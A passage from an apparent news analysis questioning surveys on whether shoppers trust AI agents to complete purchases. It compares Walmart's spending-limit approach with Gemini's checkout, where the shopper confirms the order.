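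ChannelEngine has an interest in the subject because it sells software to businesses that trade on online marketplaces, though a figure as low as 17% doesn't make AI shopping look good. Walmart (2025), which also has an interest, found in its own survey that 27% of respondents preferred AI's suggestions to those of social media influencers, and presented this as a sign of growing trust. But people can trust a chatbot to recommend a tent and still want to pay for it themselves, and influencers are an undemanding comparison because brands often pay them.

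These questions also fit Walmart's spending limits better than native checkout. An agent that buys groceries within a $100 limit completes the purchase itself, whereas in Gemini the shopper checks the order and presses the button. A better survey would show people Google's "Review your order" page and ask whether they would rather pay there or on the shop's website. In October, David Bellinger, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, still called purchases by agents an "experimental" process, but thought Walmart's controls would give people more confidence in it. The first sign of that would be the number of customers who change the default to let an agent buy without asking.
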